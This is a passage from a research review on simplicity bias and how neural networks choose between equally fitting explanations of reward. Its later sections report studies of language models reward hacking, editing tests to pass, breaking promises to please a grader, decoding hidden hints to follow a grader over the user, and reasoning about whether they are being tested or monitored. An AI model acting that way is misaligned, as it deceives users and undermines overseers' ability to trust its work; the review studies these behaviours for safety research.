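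A learned prior can still favour simple explanations. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences from two kinds of random source. In an order-1 source, the next symbol depends only on the current one, and in an order-3 source it depends on the last three. Every order-1 source is a special case of an order-3 source, so both kinds fit a sequence from an order-1 source. The transformers used order-1 statistics for such sequences and order-3 statistics only when the data required them.

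Both kinds of source were equally common in training, so the preference did not come from their frequency. It came from how thinly the complex kind spreads its probability. For a long sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the logarithm of the probability that order-s sources give to it is approximately

fit − ½ · V^s · (V − 1) · log T.

With three symbols and a sequence of length 300, the penalty is about 25 bits for order 1 and 222 bits for order 3. If both fit equally well, order 1 scores better by nearly 200 bits.

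When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 sources, the preference disappeared, and the models kept using order-3 statistics even when given an order-1 sequence. The architecture alone therefore did not produce the preference. The Bayesian account predicts this result, because the training data contained no separate class of simple sources for the models to learn.

The team also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both of two rules: copying the first bit of the input and taking the majority of three other bits. On new inputs where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 copied the first bit. The copying rule has a shorter program, but it is also less sensitive (1 against 1.5) and uses the most conspicuous position, so we can't tell from this test which kind of simplicity GPT-4's learned prior favours.

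### Training on the output of random programs

If the training tasks set the learned prior, the right tasks should produce something close to the Solomonoff prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to achieve this in *Learning Universal Predictors* by training networks on the output of random programs, since a universal computer that reads random bits produces outputs that follow the Solomonoff prior.

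The team used a minimal programming language with seven instructions. Because some programs never stop, it limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. As in Bushnaq's derivation, a program's speed makes no difference within these limits. The team trained five architectures: transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks and two kinds of recurrent network with added memory. It used three sizes of each and trained each network on 64 million sequences.

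The main measure was regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly, so the team also trained networks on two other kinds of data.

- On sources whose next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, an exact Bayesian predictor exists. The largest transformers matched it and the largest LSTMs came close.
- On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the largest transformer did best by a clear margin.
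- On random programs, larger networks had lower regret, and regret rose with the length of the program behind the sequence. All the networks beat a benchmark based on the prior probability of a shortened version of that program.

Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues call their benchmark loose and say they cannot guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. The experiment shows that ordinary training can move a learned prior toward Solomonoff's, but not how close it came.

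One of their theorems matters more for reward hypotheses. It shows that sampling programs from almost any computable distribution still gives a universal prior, equivalent to the Solomonoff prior on some other universal computer, as long as every program has some chance of appearing. Most random programs produce dull output, so the team used a skewed distribution that yielded 137 times as many interesting programs.

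Skewing the data therefore harms prediction only a little, but like any change of computer, it can reverse which of two reward hypotheses counts as simpler when they differ by a few bits. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing pretraining on code, mathematics and literature as training on a highly biased but approximately universal distribution. On that view, the choice of text determines which explanations count as simple.

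### Where the architecture takes over again

A learned prior has a clear basis only in situations like those in training. The networks in the 2024 experiments trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and within that range LSTMs and transformers made nearly the same predictions. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor worked as well as before, but LSTMs got gradually worse and transformers failed badly, probably because of how they encode position. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the architecture's biases govern behaviour outside the training range. A first disagreement between the box and the camera may also be outside the training range.

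The review points to another problem with an agent's ability to run Cohen's test. A model that learns by predicting records of other people's actions may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose the only people in those records who held up a sheet of paper already knew that reward followed the camera. A model that found itself holding up the paper might then conclude, before any reward arrived, that the proximal model was true. Reinforcement learning can correct this because the model acts and sees the consequences.

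The context a network is given also affects which rule it learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working through nested arithmetic. A standard model writes every step into one growing text, while a recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Both used the same six-layer transformer and trained on the same calculations.

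On calculations no longer than those in training, both models answered at least 99.6% correctly. On calculations one and a half to two times the maximum training length, the recursive model still scored 99.6%, while the standard one fell to 14.2%. Beyond five times that maximum, the recursive model scored 76.4% and the standard one 9.7%.

Yang and colleagues explain the gap with a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its data. Suppose the task is to accept strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and training covers every string of up to four bits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that counts, in which case the learner picks the list and rejects 000111. The full text of a calculation offers many such shortcuts, such as an earlier result that happens to equal the final answer. The team proves that if the shortest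 fitting rule that uses the full text is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the subproblem, the full-text rule will get at least one training subproblem wrong when it appears alone.

The experiments are clearer evidence for isolated contexts than for this explanation. Transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on, and the recursive model mostly avoided such inputs. Its accuracy fell when the individual subproblems also became longer.

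The theorem still shows why preferring short descriptions doesn't protect against a wrong rule that fits and is shorter than the right one. Hiding the misleading information would help, but this is hard with the box and the camera. To show the agent the box without the camera's reading, the designers would need another sensor, and the agent could then take that sensor's reading as the source of reward.

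### What pretraining on human text changes

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a network already trained on text about rewards, graders, exams and cheating. This training reduces the extra description needed for a proximal model, as the comparison of program lengths given a full world model showed. It also gives the network a basis for predicting what an AI system in its position would do.

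In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether text alone can change such expectations in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude. In one set, Claude aims to maximize reward and always reward hacks, meaning that it gets high reward by violating the intent of a request. In the other, Claude never reward hacks, and following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. Both sets discuss reward hacking without showing examples of it, and they use similar vocabulary.

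The team continued pretraining several models on one set or the other for three passes. It then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat and used other models to classify their answers and their private reasoning. The table gives the percentage of responses with each behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which it never cheats |
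|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| XL, reasoning about seeking reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reasoning about seeking reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The effect on reward hacking varied across models. One of the mid-sized models did not cheat more after the first set, and the smallest did not cheat less after the second. The criteria were also loose enough that a harmless answer could count as a hack, for example because it used pretentious language. Reasoning about reward showed a clearer pattern, increasing more in larger models after training on the documents in which Claude cheats.

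The second set of documents made the XL model think about reward more often and cheat less. Some of those documents say that a model earns reward by serving the user, so a model could take reward seriously and still behave well. This suggests that the documents changed what the models believed reward tracks, as well as how much they thought about it. But the documents also describe Claude's aims, so the experiment cannot distinguish adopting a new reward hypothesis from imitating a character.

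Realistic further training removed most of the damage. Attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program, which had risen from 0.02% to 0.09% of cases in one version of Haiku, fell to zero or close to it. Smaller effects on reward hacking and flattery sometimes remained.

### A bias from data or from the architecture

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues bears more directly on inductive bias. They first trained models to be helpful, and afterwards all the models rarely reasoned about reward. They then applied reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those trained earlier on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. The earlier text had changed how models with similar visible behaviour responded to the same reward.

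The architecture and training method were the same for both sets of documents, so neither can explain the difference. One set was larger, with 150 million tokens against 92 million, but most of the change came within the first 59 million. The comparison shows that data can change the bias. It cannot measure a built-in bias, which would affect both groups and cancel out, so the architecture may still contribute.

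Raising reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5% to 7.3% of responses multiplies its odds by about 16, a shift of about four bits. That is small compared with a gap of thousands of bits, but it could matter when two explanations are about ten bits apart. Reinforcement learning can also amplify such a lead, as in the toy model of training on many tasks.

The team placed a large block of documents about reward hacking at the end of pretraining. This was unrealistic, since ordinary text contains less about reward hacking and mixes it with other subjects. Even so, an Anthropic paper quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) suggests that ordinary pretraining has a similar influence. Adding a line to the instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable reduced how far it spread into other bad behaviour. The researchers hypothesize that the model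 had learned from its pretraining text to associate hacking with bad behaviour in general, and that the line broke this association.

Reinforcement learning can then make a model's behaviour depend much more on such beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used documents to give versions of OpenAI's o3 model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke a promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when taught that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

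### Predicting a reward hypothesis when the priors disagree

Suppose the training prior favours the distal model by ten bits, but a network has learned from text and earlier tasks to expect that reward follows the signal. Whether the prior or the learned expectation matters depends first on what the training data contained.

Imagine that a network learns to predict reward in 10,000 different rooms, and that in 100 of them the sensor's reading at some point differs from what it is meant to measure. In all 100, the recorded reward follows the sensor, because the sensor produced it. An ideal predictor would learn to expect the same in the next room, even if the proximal model, in which reward follows the sensor, took many more bits to state. Flawed rewards in a few environments could therefore teach an agent to suspect that reward follows sensors in general, even in environments with no flaw.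 If the reading is never wrong in any room, the training prior and what the network retained from pretraining determine which model it learns.

The answer also depends on whether the agent keeps learning from its context. If training has fixed a habit of raising the box's number, the training prior has in effect determined the choice permanently. An agent that compares hypotheses as it acts can switch between them without any change to its weights, and a single clear disagreement between the box and the camera can cancel a ten-bit lead. For this agent, the learned prior mainly affects which tests it tries and how it behaves before it sees the evidence.

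Language-model agents probably combine both. They have habits that training reinforced, and they can reason in text about what a grader checks. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that language models often generalize more broadly from information in their context than from similar information learned through further training. So a note in the context that the grader reads only the camera might change an agent's behaviour more than many training episodes that implied it.

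An estimate of program length applies most directly to the fixed habits. To predict what such an agent will suspect when someone walks in front of the camera, we need to know which texts it read and in which training tasks the signal differed from its target. Developers can change the texts and the tasks without changing the architecture.

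## What networks learn when two explanations fit equally well

Researchers have often trained networks on data in which two features predict the right answer equally well, then separated the features to see which one the networks had learned. These experiments are the closest laboratory versions of the box and the camera. Most use images or lists of numbers. Researchers in that field call a feature that works in training but fails elsewhere a "shortcut".

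### One simple feature against many complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates two classes using that feature alone. In the paper's main dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four cuts. Any of the 50 numbers alone is enough to classify every example.

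After training, the team shuffled some of the numbers across the test examples, which breaks their link with the class. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence. The result was the same for three types of network, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one simple number and 249 complex ones. In an image version, the team joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

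A network that learned to predict reward in this way would show no uncertainty when the box and the camera disagreed. But the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of simplicity determines what the network learns. A rule with fewer cuts also has a shorter program, lower frequency and lower sensitivity, so all of these measures predict that the network will learn the same rule.

In a second, more informative dataset, the simple number carries no information for a tenth of the examples, so a network that relies on it can be right at most 95% of the time. Each complex number requires six cuts but is enough to classify every example correctly. Networks trained on the complex numbers alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Networks that were also given the simple number relied on it exclusively and reached about 95%. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings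 did not help.

A pure preference for short descriptions does not easily explain this. Suppose each cut takes ten bits to state, which makes the complex rule 50 bits longer. The simple number leaves one bit unexplained in every tenth example, so 500 examples would make up the difference. The networks also fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples, so they must have memorised most of the ambiguous ones. In a large training set, that takes far more bits than stating the complex rule. Paren's networks similarly relied on weak, easy parities and memorisation instead of one strong parity. The order of learning is a more likely explanation. The simple number gives gradient descent a clear slope from the start, and once it has removed most of the errors, little pressure remains to find the bands.

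### How easily a network can extract a feature

Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes a similar preference in networks trained on images that vary in shape, colour and texture. When shape and colour both determined the label, the researchers could read colour almost perfectly from a trained network's internal values, but shape much less well. When shape and texture both determined it, shape was easier to read than texture. The less readable feature was sometimes harder to read from the trained network than from an untrained one, so training had partly erased it. A network that comes to rely on the camera early in training might therefore end up representing the box less well than it did before training.

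In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its availability. They encoded two hidden numbers in each 100-value input, each along its own random direction. Multiplying one of the hidden numbers by a constant greater than 1 makes it more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

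When both numbers predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied on the one with the larger scale more than an ideal classifier would. When one number's scale was 64 times as large, networks over-relied on it at the expense of the other, even though it was right only 85% of the time and the other was right 90%. The bias grew with network depth and was nearly absent in networks without a nonlinear activation function.

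The team also derived a rule for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, using several approximations. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in units of the feature's spread. The feature with the larger value of

a × μ

has more influence on the network's answers. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has about 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence as soon as its scale is about 1.24 times as large.

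Program length cannot explain this preference, because the rule "answer yes if the number is positive" is equally long at any scale. Frequency can explain it, as in the earlier case of the box and the camera on different scales. The choice of units could therefore decide whether a network relies on the box or the camera. But a larger scale also produces larger gradients, so the network may simply learn the larger-scale feature sooner.

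In images, size has the same effect as scale. When the colours of a circle and a square were equally reliable cues, an image network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. Networks that classified birds also relied on the background more than its reliability justified, and they recognised the birds better when Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour.

Availability and reliability are harder to separate when both must be measured in existing data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut agreed with the label more often. The measure also failed to detect shortcuts that a network learned later than others.

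### When more data changes the choice

Those experiments show which feature wins on a given dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another as the dataset grows. They treat learning as an attempt to describe all the training labels in as few bits as possible. If a rule takes L bits to state and leaves an average of c bits per label unexplained, then describing N labels takes

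L + N × c

bits. A simple rule has a low L, and an accurate one has a low c. The accurate rule becomes the cheaper of the two when

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂),

where rule 1 is the simple one and rule 2 the accurate one.

In the main test, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour matched the answer in 75% of the images, while its shape always gave the right answer. Colour therefore leaves about 0.81 bits per label unexplained. If shape took 2,000 more bits to describe than colour, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 2,500 images.

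The researchers estimated L by training a network on a growing set of examples and adding up its extra errors, compared with a fully trained network, on the examples that came next. A feature is therefore simple if the network learns it from few examples. They measured L on datasets in which only one feature was informative, then predicted the switch for datasets that combined several. Across many variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually instead of all at once.

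This match is impressive, but it is not evidence for program length over the order of learning, because L already includes everything that makes a feature easy for this kind of network to learn, including the scale effects that Hermann and colleagues found. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The account may also be consistent with the networks that never stopped using the 95% feature. A rule that takes many examples to learn has a large L, so those networks may have had too little data to switch.

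In another version of the test, more data led to a worse choice. Shape now gave the right answer 85% of the time. One column of pixels contained one of 100 random patterns, and each pattern determined which colour went with which answer. Pattern and colour together predicted the answer perfectly, but a network could use them only if it had memorised the patterns. Networks relied on shape when trained on medium-sized datasets and switched to pattern and colour on larger ones. They needed more data to switch when there were more patterns to memorise.

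The camera can stand in for those patterns. As long as the camera's reading matches the box, c₁ and c₂ are equal and no switch occurs. Now suppose that reward is either high or low and that the camera misreads the box once in 10,000 steps. Suppose also that the proximal model takes 3,000 more bits to describe. The distal model then leaves about 0.0015 more bits unexplained per step, so the switch to the proximal model comes after about two million steps, or roughly 200 misreadings.

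Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex rules, so such switches happen earlier. For a reward hypothesis, this means an agent that already understands cameras would need fewer mistakes before it started relying on one.

### Going right and getting the coin

The best-known example from reinforcement learning uses the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

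As a policy, "go right" is simpler than "get the coin" on nearly every measure. A program for going right need not recognise a coin or plan a path to it, so it is shorter and faster. It is also less sensitive, since moving the coin does not change what the agent does. Both policies need the same skill at dodging, so dodging does not affect the comparison. The result therefore fits all the views about simplicity and cannot show which is correct. It also fits an explanation based on learning order, because an agent can start to benefit from moving right before it has learned to recognise coins. Langosco and colleagues say only that going right appears to be easier to learn, and list simplicity and more frequent feedback as possible reasons.

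The two are much closer in simplicity as explanations of reward. "Reward comes at the far wall" and "reward comes from touching the coin" each refer to one object. The part of the agents that chose actions learned a direction as its substitute for the coin, while the part that predicted reward learned a location. Both parts learned from the same levels and rewards, so a single ranking by simplicity doesn't easily explain the difference.

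Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to seek the coin anywhere if its position in training varied within the rightmost fifth of the level. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end collected it elsewhere somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on them.

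In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time, which agrees with image networks' preference for colour over shape. But Brown and Young's maze agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour. Program length can hardly explain both results, since "yellow" and "line" take about the same number of bits to state in either maze. Differences in how the images present colour and shape are a more plausible cause.

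### Reasoning about graders in language models

In a language model, the proximal reading of reward is usually about the grader, the program or model that scores its answers. The evidence begins with a 2025 study of scheming, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, noticed that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traced such remarks to a period of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training.

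During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no such tests. More broadly, the model reasoned more often about how tasks are scored or monitored, in both alignment tests and engineering tasks, and it searched its surroundings for a grading program more often. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight increased steadily while total reasoning stayed about the same.

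Safety training reduced the share of responses with reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. Misbehaviour also almost disappeared in the log test, though OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

These observations of what a model writes do not show which reading controls its behaviour when the two conflict. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* creates such a conflict. The user asks for an odd or even number, while a hint in the prompt indicates that the other kind will score higher. Later versions of o3 from the same training run followed the hint more often than earlier ones when it referred to a score or a grade, but not when it referred to a cost or a loss. A later version also decoded and followed a hint written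 in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

Simplicity alone would not lead a model to work out an encoded hint instead of obeying the user. Obeying the user is the shorter rule and takes far less computation. If the late model had a bias towards speed, something stronger outweighed it.

Højmark and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They applied the document method of their promise-breaking test to coding style. One copy of a model learned that graders prefer, say, single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use single quotation marks, the measure is

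logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(grader prefers double),

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Each copy has to learn about both parties, because models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. The team tested the method on models trained to please a known party, and it identified the right one in nearly every comparison, with exceptions mainly for the model trained to please users.

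The design suits this question because the two behaviours are equally simple. Single and double quotation marks are equally easy to describe and produce, and the sets of documents had matching lengths. The team tested four versions of o3 from the same training run and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and all the evidence comes from a single training run.

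In the earlier promise-breaking result, the grader's supposed preference shifted the early version's behaviour by about one bit and the late version's by about six, after converting the odds into bits. The architecture was the same throughout, so a fixed prior over functions cannot explain the increase, though it may have helped determine where the model started.

### Why such cases do not isolate simplicity

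The obvious alternative explanation is that attending to the grader earned more reward. It clearly did for two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks they could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both. When the grader's supposed preference between two coding styles changed, use of the preferred style shifted by 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The team's documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit them. But training rewarded cheating throughout, so explaining why the models came to attend to graders doesn't require a theory of simplicity.

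The case of o3 is less clear. OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking remained very rare across all its training environments during this period. If thinking about the grader increased reward, it may have done so legitimately, for example by leading the model to consider hidden tests and write more careful code. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 model earned less reward in training when its internal representation of the grader was suppressed. The representation therefore helped at least one model earn reward, even when the model wrote nothing about the grader.

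Besides simplicity, possible explanations include repeated reinforcement across many tasks and pretraining on text about reward hacking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motives such as reward-seeking are plausible partly because they are simple goals that generalize well across training. Simplicity and generality predict the same thing for these models, since a concern with the grader is both easy to state and useful on every task.

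### The experiment that is still missing

To decide which measure of simplicity governs training, an experiment would make the distal and proximal readings earn exactly the same reward and then vary one measure at a time. Small networks would be enough to start. One group of input bits would determine the box's number and another group the camera's number, each either 0 or 1. The network would train only on inputs where the two numbers agree, with the shared number as the reward. Researchers would then test it on inputs where the numbers disagree and record which one its output matches.

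The table gives a possible pair of readings for each measure. Researchers would need to swap the roles of the box and the camera in half of the runs, so that other differences between the two inputs could not affect the result.

| What varies | One reading | The other reading | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | Parity of four of its eight bits | The same, with the answer reversed for one particular input | Average sensitivity, exactly 4 |
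| Running time | Four rounds of a rule that scrambles a long code | 64 rounds of the same rule | Length, to within a few bits, and sensitivity |
| Sensitivity | Parity of five bits out of 13 | Parity of the other eight | Length, and three rounds of combining bits in pairs |

In the first pair, it takes eight bits to specify which of the 256 possible inputs is the exception. Under a prior of 2^-K, about 256 networks should therefore learn the plain parity for every one that learns the parity with an exception. If the exponent were half as large, the ratio would be 16 to 1. An experiment could distinguish these ratios with tens of thousands of training runs, and the Oxford group has already trained a small network a million times.

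In the third pair, neither reading is longer, because a list of five bits out of 13 also identifies the other eight. The two parities agree on the 4,096 inputs with an even number of ones and disagree on the remaining 4,096. If program length alone mattered, networks would choose each reading about half the time. A bias towards low sensitivity would favour the five-bit parity.

The second pair is the hardest to build. The codes must be too long for the network to store every answer in a table. Gradient descent would probably never discover 64 rounds of scrambling from the final bit alone, so researchers would have to teach the network the individual steps first.

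Parities are hard to learn even without scrambling, so the order of learning could distort all three comparisons. Researchers could measure how quickly a network learns each reading on its own, as Marty and colleagues did, and give the slower one a head start. They could also repeat the runs with a different activation function. If the odds changed but the program lengths didn't, the architecture would be responsible. Training some networks by reinforcement and others on labelled examples would show whether reinforcement amplifies a small early lead, as Geodesic's analysis predicts.

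For language models, a first version could combine the method of Højmark and colleagues with a cleaner training run. Developers would train a model only on tasks where the grader's verdict always matches what they want and knowing about the grader gives no advantage. They would then use documents to separate the grader's verdict from what they want, and compare early and late versions of the model. If the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, extra reward could not be the reason. The developers could then vary how long a description of the grader's preference is, or how much reasoning is needed to infer that preference, and see whether the effect changes.
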